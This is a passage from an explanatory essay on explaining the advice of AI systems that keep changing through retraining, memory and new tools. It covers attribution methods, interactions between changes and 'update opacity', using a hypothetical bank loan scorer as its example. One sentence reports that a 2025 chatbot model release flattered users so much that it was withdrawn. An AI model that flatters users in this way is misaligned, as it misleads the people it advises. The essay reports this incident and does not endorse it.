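# Explaining advice from AI systems that keep adapting

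## Adaptive advisers and what it means to explain them

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes while people are using it. It may learn from new data, run under new settings, build up a memory of its users or gain new tools. Many systems that now advise people are adaptive, including chatbots and software that suggests a programmer's next line of code. An explanation of such a system's advice is an account, given to a particular person, of why the system gave that advice. Researchers have developed many methods for generating explanations, nearly all designed for systems that stay the same.

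European law has a narrow notion of adaptation. The EU's AI Act says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), notes that a recital of the Act ties adaptiveness to self-learning, and that a system can count as AI without it. Another firm's summary, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, adds that an adaptive system can produce different results from the same inputs at different times. A new instruction or a stored note about the user can have the same effect, so a wider sense of adaptation that includes these changes is more useful for explaining advice.

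In a hypothetical case, a loan officer at a small bank works with a system that scores each application from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 65 or above. Every month the system updates its scoring based on which borrowers repaid. When the officer overrules it and types in her reason, the system stores the correction and applies it to later applications. In spring the bank connects the system to a tool that reads applicants' bank statements. The officer makes the decisions and has to justify them. An applicant who scored 58 in March may score 66 in June with the same documents, and he will want to know why his score changed.

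### How a system changes during use

A system's version is its complete state at one moment: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), settings, memory and tools. Five kinds of change turn one version into another, and they differ in ways that matter to anyone who later has to explain the system's advice.

Learning from a data stream is the most continuous form of adaptation, because the system updates its weights in small steps as new cases arrive. Pure examples are rare among products that advise people, but the code editor Cursor comes close. In September 2025 the company said it releases new versions of its suggestion model several times a day and trains on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

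In periodic retraining, a developer collects a batch of data, trains the model again, tests the result and releases it, often under the old name. OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, without renaming it, so users could not tell from the name that the model had changed. One such release, in late April 2025, flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

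Personalisation adjusts the system for one user without changing it for others. Omnipod 5, an automated insulin pump, recalculates its baseline dose from the wearer's own recent insulin use each time the wearer changes the pod, about every three days. Every wearer has the same algorithm but a different baseline, so two people with the same glucose reading can get different doses.

Stored memory is usually personal too, but it doesn't have to change the model's weights. The system keeps records of earlier sessions and adds them to the input of later ones, as ChatGPT has done with users' past conversations since April 2025. These records are easier to read and delete than a lesson that training has spread over millions of weights.

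Finally, a provider can replace the whole model. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o as an option, then restored it for paying users after complaints. A user's stored memories can remain after a replacement, and the new model then reads them.

Between April and August of the same year, ChatGPT went through retraining, gained a new kind of memory and had its model replaced. The loan system also changes in several ways. It is retrained monthly, it stores corrections, and it has a new tool, which changes what the advice can be based on even if the model's weights stay the same.

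### The person and the system as one unit

The loan officer changes too. After some months she has learned that the score is too harsh on seasonal workers, so she reads their files more carefully. Her corrections then change the scores, which in turn change what she looks out for. A person and an AI system that make decisions together form a human-AI system, and change on both sides is called co-adaptation.

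Research on hybrid intelligence studies people and AI systems working together. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as combining human and artificial intelligence to reach complex goals, with better results than either could reach alone, while each keeps learning from the other. Its example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from the moves of expert players, beat world-class professionals, and then changed how professionals play. Because the definition requires success, it describes an aim better than it describes what happens in offices. A loan officer and a scoring system may do worse together than either would alone, and may learn bad habits from each other, but they are still a human-AI system.

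Holter and El-Assady (2024) propose a more neutral scheme in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, based on a literature survey and interviews with nine researchers. One of its questions is whether the human, the AI or both adapt. "Neither" is not an option, because they assume that a person who works with a system always learns something. So even if the model is frozen after training, the pair of human and AI still changes. Holter and El-Assady call a system co-adaptive when both sides can learn, and they concede that the human side is hard to model.

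The demand that such systems be both adaptive and explainable goes back to *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which set four challenges for hybrid systems, that they be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. *Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities* (de Boer and Stork, 2024) abbreviates these to CARE. The argument for adaptation is that tasks, teams, preferences and outside conditions all shift, so nobody can fix a system's competences before it goes into use. Explanation is needed because people want a stable picture of the system they work with, so that they can predict and control it.

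These two demands conflict because the user wants a stable picture of a system that its builders designed to change. Akata and colleagues write that highly adaptive systems are hard to explain because "data, settings, concepts, and competences all interact" in a decision. They call for an architecture that keeps track of every change, so that someone can trace why the system made a specific decision at a specific time, and that can also communicate this to different kinds of users. They don't say how to build one. None of the five research questions they list under explainability concerns a system that has changed since it gave the advice.

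### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, explanation

Researchers often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) reviewed 222 papers and tried to separate the terms by the questions users would ask. The transparency questions they found included how the system produces an output and how its makers developed it and keep improving it. The explainability questions were more about single cases, such as whether to trust a particular prediction or why a recommendation is at the top. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups overlap, so any definition of the terms has to be partly stipulated.

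Transparency means that information about a system's parts, data, versions and changes is available. Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output without further help, as with a short table of points for income and debts. Explainability means that what a system does can be explained faithfully, either because the model is interpretable or because some method can recover its reasons. An explanation is the account that a particular person actually gets, and it can be partial. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) defines an explanation as a tool that helps people understand certain aspects of a model, and adds that it need not capture the model's full behaviour.

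Transparency, interpretability and explanation can each occur without the others. If the bank published all the weights of a large neural network, along with its training data, the system would be about as transparent as a system can be, but the loan officer still couldn't follow how it produced a single score. If the bank instead scored applicants with a ten-line table of points and kept the table secret, the model would be interpretable but not transparent to the applicant. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites the computer scientist Ed Felten, who treats confidentiality and complexity as separate obstacles and includes loans among the decisions where he thinks secrecy does harm. Even while keeping its table secret, the bank could give a rejected applicant an explanation by writing to tell him, truthfully, that it turned him down because of his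 debts.

Adaptation adds a case that the usual definitions do not cover. Suppose the bank keeps its ten-line table but recomputes the points every night. The table is readable each morning, so the model is interpretable every day. Yet an officer who learned the table on Monday will misjudge applications by Friday, and the new table does not show her why the points changed. Not knowing why they changed is one form of what philosophers call update opacity.

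### Three basic forms of explanation

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain among the members of a coalition. Suppose the average applicant scores 60, this applicant scores 58, and the two differ only in debts and income. Replacing the average debts with his lowers the score to 50, and then replacing the average income with his raises it to 58. In the other order, his income first raises the score to 64 and his debts then lower it to 58. So his debts lower the score by 10 or 6 points, depending on the order, and his income raises it by 8 or 4. SHAP takes the averages, −8 for debts and +6 for income, which account for the whole difference: 60 − 8 + 6 = 58. Another common method, LIME, has the system score many slightly altered copies of the application and fits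 a simple model to those scores. Both methods rank the inputs, but Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions* that such a ranking is often hard to make sense of when there are thousands of inputs.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the advice. For example, the applicant would have scored 65 with €3,000 less debt. This suits the way people ask for explanations because, as Akata and colleagues note, an everyday "why?" usually means "why this and not that?". Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the requirements for a good counterfactual. The change must flip the decision, it should be small and involve few features, the person must be able to make it (nobody can become younger), and the resulting applicant should resemble people who exist.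 These aims conflict, and even very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals for the same case. An applicant might learn from one method that paying off a credit card would have changed the advice, and from another that asking for a smaller loan would have, and both can be true.

Explanation by concepts replaces single inputs with categories that a person would recognise. It matters most for text and images, where one word or one pixel means little. A typical method, TCAV, collects examples of a concept, finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them from other examples, and measures how far a step in that direction would shift the output. Stefanowski and his co-workers used a related technique on networks that detected smiles in photographs. The networks kept classifying people with neckties as not smiling. Neckties correlated with gender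 in the training photographs, so they could serve as a proxy for it. A heat map of pixels would only highlight a patch on someone's chest, whereas the concept "necktie" gives a reason that a person can understand. The loan system might similarly have picked up a concept like "irregular income" from bank statements, although it isn't a field on any form. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that concept methods typically establish a correlation between a concept and the network's internal state, which doesn't show whether the concept caused the output.

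### What makes an account reliable

A user can rely on an explanation if it is faithful, it is true of a stated version of the system, and she can act on it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the advice. It is easily confused with fidelity, a common measure for methods that explain a complicated model by building a simple stand-in. Fidelity is the extent to which the stand-in gives the same answers as the model. If the score depends on debts, and nearly everybody in town with large debts also rents, a stand-in that looks only at renting will reproduce the scores almost perfectly. But its explanation, "rejected because you rent", is wrong, and an applicant who believes it will try to improve his score by buying a flat. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti that compared explanations with known correct ones. Rule-based methods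 missed relevant features as the number of features grew, and attribution methods gave some features the wrong weight.

Asking users which explanation they like does not settle the matter either. In a master's thesis that Stefanowski describes, Zofia Frackowiak showed people photographs of animals, each with up to six highlighted versions meant to show which parts of the image a network had used, and asked them to pick the best one or two, or none. Across 148 completed surveys, a method called ProtoPNet scored 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for its rivals. But respondents had also stated which body parts they considered important for recognising each animal, and for some animals their choices followed those expectations. ProtoPNet's scores were related to the importance respondents gave to stripes on zebras and tigers, and another method's to the importance they gave to the elephant's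 trunk. People seem to like explanations that match the reasons they would have given themselves, which may differ from what the network used.

The version matters because an explanation describes one state of the system. Without a version, "Your debts lowered your score by eight points" is as incomplete as a share price without a date. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for how constant explanations stay as a model changes. The score is computed by taking the attribution for one input at successive saved states of the model and averaging how much it changes from each state to the next. A value near 1 means that it hardly changes. This helps detect methods whose attributions change a lot when the model has barely changed. It would be a mistake to use the score as a definition of reliability, because an attribution can stay constant and be wrong, and an explanation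 should change if retraining has changed the basis for the system's advice.

Whether someone can act on an explanation depends on who she is. The applicant can pay off a debt. The loan officer can check his debt figure, ask for another document, overrule the score or enter a correction, and she needs to know which of these the case calls for. Researchers have rarely checked whether their methods help with any of this. According to one review that Stefanowski cites, 97% of the papers examined said that explanations serve users, but most of them had run no user study. Akata and colleagues wrote in 2020 that studies consistently find explanations increase users' trust and their ability to tell whether a decision is accurate. Six years later, Stefanowski still lists whether explanations raise trust at all as an open question. Unfaithful explanations can also raise trust, so it would be the wrong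 target here anyway.

### A system that adapts and an explanation that adapts

Holter and El-Assady distinguish adaptation that improves performance of the task from adaptation that improves communication. In lending, for example, software can explain the same score in two lines to a loan officer, in a table to the bank's auditor, and in plain language to the applicant. The score may also change every month while the explanation keeps the same template.

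In practice, it can be hard to distinguish learning a user's preferences from learning the task. Holter and El-Assady discuss a system in which six software agents help an analyst sort documents into topics. The agents first collect data on what the analyst accepts and rejects, and later make some changes by themselves. The only correct sorting is one the analyst finds useful, so when the agents learn her preferences, they are also learning the task.

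Loans are different because borrowers either repay or don't, and here the confusion is harmful. Suppose the officer keeps dismissing the remark that an applicant has been in his job for only a year. She may mean that she is tired of reading about job tenure, or that tenure should count for less. If the system treats the dismissals as a preference about wording, it will drop tenure from its explanations but keep using it in the scores. She will then like the explanations more, even though they describe the scoring less faithfully than before.

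### Methods built for a model that stays the same

In the standard set-up, a function *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y* = *f*(*x*), and an explanation relates *x* to *y*. SHAP, counterfactuals and concept methods all treat *f* as what Chaduvula and colleagues call "a fixed decision structure". Stefanowski writes that explanations made under this assumption can become stale, inconsistent over time and misleading once data and models evolve. He is referring to work on concept drift, a change in the world that alters the relation between inputs and correct answers, such as a recession that makes once-safe borrowers default. Attempts to cope with drift often reapply a static method at intervals, which shows that something changed but not why.

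Memory and tools also complicate the set-up, because the score then depends on what the system has stored and what its tools return, as well as on the application form. Chaduvula and colleagues tried attribution methods on an ordinary classification task and on tasks done by AI agents, which are language models that work in many steps and call on tools. The methods gave stable rankings of features on the classification task. On the agent tasks, which included airline customer service, they could show which kinds of behaviour went along with success overall, but could not reliably find what had gone wrong in a particular run. The logs of the runs were more useful. A language model read each complete log and marked whether the run had met or violated each requirement on a list, such as correct use of tools. Failures to keep consistent track of the state of the task were much more common in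 failed runs. The experiment looked at change within a single run, not at retraining between customers, so it probably understates the difficulty for an adviser like the bank's.

In an adaptive adviser, *f* itself changes from month to month, and by June the officer has a bank-statement reader that she did not have in March. She can get an attribution, a counterfactual or a list of concepts for either score when the system produces it. But the applicant asks her why the same papers were worth 58 points in March and 66 in June, and whether the advice to pay off €3,000 was any good. It is an open question which kinds of explanation people in their position can rely on when the system keeps changing.

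## Data, settings, concepts and competences in one piece of advice

The bank could give four kinds of explanation to the applicant whose score rose from 58 to 66, each involving a different ingredient of the advice. The system might have learned from more borrowers since March (data), or someone might have changed a rule (settings). The system might now detect a pattern in his file that it used to miss (concepts), or it might now be able to read his bank statements (competences).

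Data are the examples the model was trained on and the records it reads for the case at hand. Settings are what people or software configure without training the model, such as the approval threshold of 65 or a written instruction. A concept is a category or feature the system has learned to represent and uses in its decisions, such as "irregular income". A competence is something the system can do at a given moment, either from training or by using a tool.

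The list comes from a sentence by Akata and colleagues and is a way to organize the subject, not an established theory. Others organize it differently. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists several meanings of transparency, including transparency of data, algorithms and decisions. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, sort the editable parts of an AI agent into routing, harness (the software that runs the model and its tools), knowledge, prompts and skills. That suits an engineer deciding which part to repair, but the four ingredients are more useful to someone who wants a reason for the advice.

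The boundaries between data, settings, concepts and competences are not sharp. Suppose a bank officer overrules a score and types "seasonal work is steady work in this town". If the system stores her sentence as a note and reads it next time, it is data. If an engineer turns it into a rule that adds five points for seasonal workers, it is a setting. After a few retrainings on her corrections, the model may have a concept of steady seasonal work. If she turns out to be wrong, the bank has to delete the note in the first case, change the rule in the second and retrain the model in the third.

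### The layers of a present-day assistant

Suppose the officer also uses a general assistant built on a language model, as many office workers did in 2026. Its advice has several sources. One is the system instructions, which are text that the business places before every conversation. Another is skill files, which are written procedures that the model loads for a particular kind of task, such as checking a guarantor.

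| Layer | What it mainly carries | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Concepts and trained competences | The model's developer, by training |
| System instructions | Settings | The developer and the business that deploys the assistant |
| User memory | Data about the user, and preferences that work as settings | The user, and the assistant when it saves a note |
| Retrieved documents | Data for the case | Whoever maintains the documents |
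| Tools | Competences, and the data they return | The business and the tool's supplier |
| Skill files | Competences written out as procedures | The business, and sometimes the user |

Every layer contains more than one ingredient. A skill file on guarantors may also contain a setting, such as a rule that guarantors must be under 70, and the model can follow the file only if its weights hold a usable concept of a guarantor.

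Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a deployed system of this kind, which handles customer service for a food-delivery company in seven regions. They represent the model's context as a triple of skills, tools and prompts, and define the right action relative to that context. The company's business owners revise all three on their own schedule, so a refund that was correct last week may be a mistake under this week's procedure. Revisions change the model's input but not its weights, so until the next round of training the model has to follow rules it may never have encountered.

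A changed answer therefore doesn't show which layer changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to changing temperatures using a control rule that may never change. Similarly, a language model's answers can vary with its instructions and documents while its weights stay fixed. The officer can inspect some layers herself, such as the memory, though the assistant may not be able to tell her which memory it used. She can't inspect others, and the supplier of the statement reader could update it without telling even the bank.

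### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

The officer can't go through the layers one at a time and add up what she finds if changing one layer alters how the others work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine learning systems behave this way and calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, the model may weight or use all its other inputs differently, and adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, thresholds, data selection and nearly anything else an engineer might adjust.

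This happens because a model learns all its weights together. Suppose the old loan model gave points for long job tenure because tenure was the best available sign of steady income. Once the model learns to use bank statements, which are a better sign, it gives tenure less weight. An applicant with twenty years in the same job may then lose points, although nobody decided anything about tenure.

The four ingredients also depend on one another in more specific ways. For example, new data can lead the model to form a new concept. If the bank starts lending to delivery riders, the model may learn to distinguish income that varies around a stable average from income that is declining, which it had no need to do for the bank's earlier customers.

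Concepts, in turn, give thresholds their meaning. Suppose the score estimates the chance that a borrower will repay, and retraining changes what counts as repaying, from never missing an instalment to paying everything back in the end. The threshold setting is still 65, but some people who used to fall below it now pass. Sculley and colleagues complain that systems often store such quantities as bare numbers, with no record of what they measure.

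Tools and concepts also depend on each other, since a tool may supply inputs that only a newly learned concept can use. Even improving a tool can do harm. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that uses a badly calibrated input signal and has probably adjusted to its errors. If someone quietly corrects the signal, the model keeps compensating for errors that no longer exist.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such dependence matters in an AI agent that handled simulated telecom support. They prepared five changes, including a different support manual, an extra instruction and a switch that stopped the agent from calling several tools at once. On each of 220 tasks, they made the changes one after another, in two different orders, and an automatic evaluator judged at each stage whether the agent had solved the task. Changes made alone altered the outcome in 11.36% of cases, compared with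 31.02% for changes made in combination with others. Four of the five altered the outcome in at most 1.25% of cases when made alone, but in 21% to 31% of the combinations. Testing the changes one at a time would have missed 89% of the task-change pairs in which the change ever had an effect.

In 472 of 1,100 such pairs, the effect of a change also differed in sign between the orders. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each order only twice and language-model agents' results vary from run to run. On a separate set of tasks, rerunning the unchanged agent turned about 12% of its failures into successes.

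Liu (2026), by contrast, concludes in *More Is Not Always Better* that one can largely judge components independently. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) with a small language model on questions that require several facts. A formula that added a fixed amount for each component, whatever else was present, accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores. Adding terms for pairs of components made the formula worse at predicting combinations it had not seen.

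I would not take this to settle the matter for explanations, though the result is a useful check on the CACE slogan.

Much of the variation in Liu's scores came from whether the agent had tools, since the average was 0.204 with them and 0.043 without. The scores were also averages over 100 questions, which can hide an effect that helps in one case and hurts in another. Yuan and colleagues looked at single tasks, which is closer to the situation of an applicant asking about his own score. Liu also found that letting the tool-using agent reflect on its own steps lowered its score by 0.072 with the small model and raised it by 0.072 with a larger one. That comparison used a single run of each, but it suggests that a component's contribution can depend on the model's weights.

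### Two changes that only work together

A self-employed applicant scored 55 in March. Since then the bank has retrained the model on new repayment data and connected the statement reader. The bank kept the old parts, so it can run her application through all four combinations:

| | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the statement reader | 55 | 58 |
| With the statement reader | 56 | 70 |

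The new data alone add 3 points, because self-employed borrowers have been repaying a little better than before. The statement reader alone adds 1 point. It provides twelve months of income and spending figures, but the old model can only use them to confirm the income on the form. The new data include borrowers with statements, and the retrained model has learned from them to recognise a business that earns unevenly but always keeps a reserve. It needs the statement reader to find that pattern in her file, and with both changes she scores 70.

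Neither change alone would have brought her to 65. The data alone adds 3 points and the tool alone adds 1, so the other 11 points of the rise from 55 to 70 appear only when both are present. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction.

The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide a score among inputs, can also divide a rise in the score among changes. In both cases, it averages each contribution over the possible orders. If the data come first, they add 3 points and the tool then adds 12. If the tool comes first, it adds 1 point and the data then add 14. The data therefore get (3 + 14) / 2 = 8.5 points and the tool gets (1 + 12) / 2 = 6.5, which add up to the total rise of 15.

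For *n* changes, the share of change *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* runs through every set of changes that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of changes in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only those changes made. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, changes that always contribute equally get equal shares, a change that never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two scores are added together, each change's share of the sum is the sum of its separate shares.

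Researchers have applied the rule to several of the ingredients. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides an agent's performance among modules such as planning and reflection, by swapping modules in every combination. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the rule to an agent's tools, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a fall in a model's performance among the shifts in the data behind it. The number of combinations doubles with every change, so after a month with ten changes the bank would have to run 1,024 versions of its system. To limit the number of runs, *AgentSHAP* uses a random sample of orders.

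### What the shares leave out

The officer can see from the shares that both changes mattered, but not that 11 of the 15 points depended on having both. With two changes, each one's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction, so the data's 8.5 points are 3 + 5.5 and the tool's 6.5 are 1 + 5.5.

At another bank, the data alone might raise a score from 55 to 63.5 and the tool alone might raise it to 61.5, with no interaction between them. The shares would be the same as at this bank. But if the statement reader broke down for a day, the applicant would score 63.5 there and 58 here. An officer at this bank who reads "data: 8.5 points" as the effect of the data alone overestimates that effect by 5.5 points.

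The split also depends on which outcome is being explained. The applicant probably cares more about the recommendation than her score. The recommendation was no in three of the four combinations and yes in the fourth. Dividing the credit for that result gives each change half.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. The officer may want to compare June with April, when the tool was already in place and the applicant would have scored 56. Retraining then accounts for the whole rise of 14 points. If she asks about the whole period since March and follows the actual sequence of events, she attributes 1 point to the tool and 14 to the data. The Shapley value averages the attributions from this sequence with those from a hypothetical one in which the bank retrained first. This isn't wrong, but the result no longer describes the actual order of events.

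The shares also depend on how the bank counts the changes. Suppose the new training data came in two batches, and the 11 extra points need both batches and the tool. If the bank counts the batches as separate changes, it splits those points three ways, and the tool's share falls from 6.5 to about 4.7, even though the system and the applicant are the same as before.

Some combinations may not exist. If the old model had no input for bank statements, for example, there is no score for the tool alone. An analyst could enter 55, reasoning that an unconnected tool does nothing, which would change the shares to 9 and 6. He could also refuse to separate the two changes. Either choice is defensible, but the officer should know which one the analyst made.

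*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty in explaining why a model's average prediction moves as its applicants change. The proportions of all groups must add up to 100%, so an analyst can't vary the proportion of employed people on low incomes without changing that of another group. How much of the shift is attributed to each group then depends on which other group the analyst picks. The method instead uses quantities that can vary separately, such as the proportion of applicants who have jobs and the proportion of those with jobs who earn under $50,000. It reports any part of the shift that these don't account for as "unexplained". For a model that predicted breast cancer from 100 decision trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the shift, depending on which tree supplied the groups. The method selects the tree that leaves the smallest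 part unexplained.

With two changes, the table of four scores serves the officer better than the shares do. From the table, she can truthfully tell the applicant that neither the retraining nor the statement reader was enough alone, but the two together were. With ten changes, the full table is too long to read, and shares may be the best summary, though they should come with the baseline and the largest interactions.

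### Tracing a change to its cause

The four scores were possible only because the bank could rerun the application with each part swapped separately. Jiang and colleagues study failures of their customer-service agent the same way, replaying the conversation where they can while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. They warn that a procedure that changed shortly before a failure did not necessarily cause it, and they keep a label for failures with several causes or an unknown cause.

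They do this before training because a wrong diagnosis can get into the weights. Suppose the statement reader misreads some amounts and makes people look poorer than they are. The officer keeps correcting the scores, and the bank trains the model on her corrections, so the model learns to compensate for the reader's errors. When the supplier repairs the reader, the model keeps compensating, and people start getting scores that are too high. This is the badly calibrated signal that Sculley and colleagues describe, except that here the bank itself has trained the error into the model.

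Reading the record of a run is a poor substitute for such experiments. Yuan and colleagues gave a language model the full log of each failed telecom task, with descriptions of the five parts that could be replaced, and asked it which to replace. In 41% of cases it picked a part whose replacement would have helped, compared with 37% for choosing at random. A predictor trained on the results of actual replacements reached 81% without replaying the new case. It could also give no answer when the evidence was too weak.

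If the cause lies in the training data, the method Pfahler and Morik (2022) describe in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* can help identify which data. Training is a long series of small updates, and a layer's final weights *W* are the sum of all the updates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. The layer's response to an input *x* is therefore also a sum: *Wx* = Δ₁*x* + Δ₂*x* + … By storing every update, they can look up which ones pushed the response in its final direction, and which training examples produced those updates. They tested this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. For credit scoring, they suggest showing totals for whole classes of examples, since a bank can't justify one customer's score by showing her another customer's file.

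The sum is exact, but as with the Shapley value, a borrower's term is not the difference that removing him from the training data would have made. Each update started from the weights that earlier updates had left, so his removal would have changed everything the model learned afterwards.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a change in a model's behaviour to the training examples that contributed to it. The method takes a question that the model answered differently before and after a round of training and runs both answers through the earlier model. The difference in the model's internal activity gives a direction for the change in behaviour, which the method uses to find those examples. It does not compare the two versions' reasons for their answers, which is a further task.

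### Concepts without a word

The officer has so far had names for everything she might want to mention, but a model's concepts may not have names. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) treats concepts as building blocks of thought that people connect into explanations, as when "zebra" is explained through "horse-like" and "striped". A network's internal representations come from statistical regularities, and they may match no human concept or a surprising one. Holmberg and colleagues mention a network that recognised basketball more by the players' jerseys than by the ball.

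Suppose the loan model has learned to recognise accounts that run nearly empty in the middle of each month and always recover before the rent is due, and that this pattern counts in the applicant's favour. The officer has no word for the pattern, and the nearest term on her list is "irregular income", which is wrong because many of these people earn the same amount every month. An explanation restricted to her vocabulary might still use that term and would sound sensible.

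In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a system should explain itself in terms its users already understand, whatever it uses internally. They recognise that the list of terms will usually be incomplete. In one of their projects, users supply concepts and examples of each, and the software tries to build an explanation from them. If it can't, it treats the failure as a sign that a concept is missing. It could then highlight the relevant part of the case and ask the user what she would call it. That works if she has a word for it that nobody has entered yet. If she has no such concept, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system might have to teach it, as tutoring software does.

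The best-known attempt at such teaching used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for directions in its internal representation that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the directions that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and tried new positions. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no comparison group, practice may account for part of the gain. The method is also demanding, since the grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, had to work out the ideas from the moves. Still, the study shows that one can try to teach a concept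 without first naming it.

In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed another approach, which is to add a new word for a concept to a language model's vocabulary. Training on examples of the concept adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word. People can then use the word in their instructions. Later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe what such words meant. They checked the descriptions by substituting them for the word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. A description can pass this test and still mislead people, because some descriptions contained words that had the right effect on the model but seemed unrelated to the concept to a human reader.

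The two approaches could work together for the officer. The bank might show her ten accounts with the mid-month pattern and ten without it, let her practise on new ones, and agree with her on a name for the pattern, such as "tight but punctual". If she can then sort accounts as the model does, explanations for her can use the name. Applicants haven't had that training, so they would still need a description of the pattern as it appears in their own statements.

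### What the system can do now

Users probably misjudge competence more often than the other ingredients, because it can change without any visible sign. In March the system couldn't read bank statements, so the officer had to read them herself. If nobody tells her that it now can, she will count the same evidence twice, once through the score and once through her own judgement. If she has heard only that the system "reads statements now", she may rely on it for a handwritten ledger or a foreign-currency account, which it may not be able to process.

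In 2019, Mueller and colleagues wrote that explaining becomes "a moving target" when a system keeps learning in use, because the range of things it can do keeps changing. They argued that an explanation should cover how the system improves as well as how it works, and that users should be able to explore where it fails, especially near the limits of its competence. An expert group advising the EU likewise wrote that people "must be informed of the system's capabilities and limitations", in guidelines quoted in *Varieties of transparency*. Because an adaptive system's capabilities and limitations can change, this information needs to include the date it applies to.

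The configuration lists the tools that are switched on, but how well the system uses them has to be tested. Before each release, Jiang and colleagues generate a simulation test from the current procedures and freeze it, so that every candidate model is tested on those procedures. In a separate step, they inspect the resulting conversations for failures. Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, while accuracy in the simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. After the first round, the model completed more simulated cases than the untrained model but also produced more confirmed failures, and a single figure for competence would have hidden one of these changes. The inspection counts only confirmed failures, so the true rate may be higher.

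An outside model carries out the inspection because Jiang and colleagues expect a model that diagnoses its own failures to reinforce its errors. However, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large language models could predict fairly well whether they would answer a question correctly, although their stated probabilities were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task. This is a problem for an adaptive adviser, because its users know least about its newest competences.

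A test result over thousands of files is a starting point for the officer, but she also needs to know whether the competence was there in the case in front of her. If a note beside the score showed that the reader had processed eleven of the twelve monthly statements but failed on December's, she would know which page to read herself.

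## Why updates leave users unable to follow the system

The applicant who scored 58 in March and 66 in June could get a correct explanation of each score and still not learn why they differ. Suppose the average applicant scores 60 in both months. For March, SHAP attributes −8 points to his debts and +6 to his income. For June, it attributes −3 to his debts and +9 to his income. By comparing the two explanations, the officer can tell him that his debts now lower his score by five fewer points and his income raises it by three more. She still can't tell him whether new repayment data, the statement reader or a changed rule caused the change.

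*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduces the term "update opacity" for this kind of problem, broadly described as users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. The paper's formal definition is narrower. It covers cases where even experts who inspect a model can't say, in general, why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

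### How it differs from ordinary opacity

A large neural network is opaque even if nobody updates it. Hatherley takes two terms for this from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Inference opacity means experts can't say why the model turns a given input into a given output, because it has far more weights than anyone can keep in mind. Training opacity means they can't say how the training data led to those weights. Hatherley classes update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity that concerns the relation between versions of a model rather than a single version.

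This classification suits large networks better than simple models. The bank recomputes its ten-line table every night, and an officer who has kept Monday's and Friday's copies can say exactly why an applicant's score fell, for example because the points for owning a home went from five to two. This case has no update opacity by the formal definition, but it does by the broad description, because the officer doesn't know why the points changed. She lacks something closer to an understanding of the training. A full explanation of a changed score would cover both how the versions differ and why.

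The same difficulty can arise between copies of a system. If two branches of the bank retrained their copies separately, an applicant could score 58 at one and 66 at the other on the same afternoon. The branches' data wouldn't have to differ much, since even the order of the training examples can affect the result.

Hatherley also points out that the latest version isn't necessarily right when it disagrees with an earlier one. Users of opaque systems already have to decide how far to revise their own judgement when a system they can't question contradicts it, which philosophers call the reconciliation problem. After an update, the officer may also have to decide which version of the system to believe.

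### The argument

Hatherley doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

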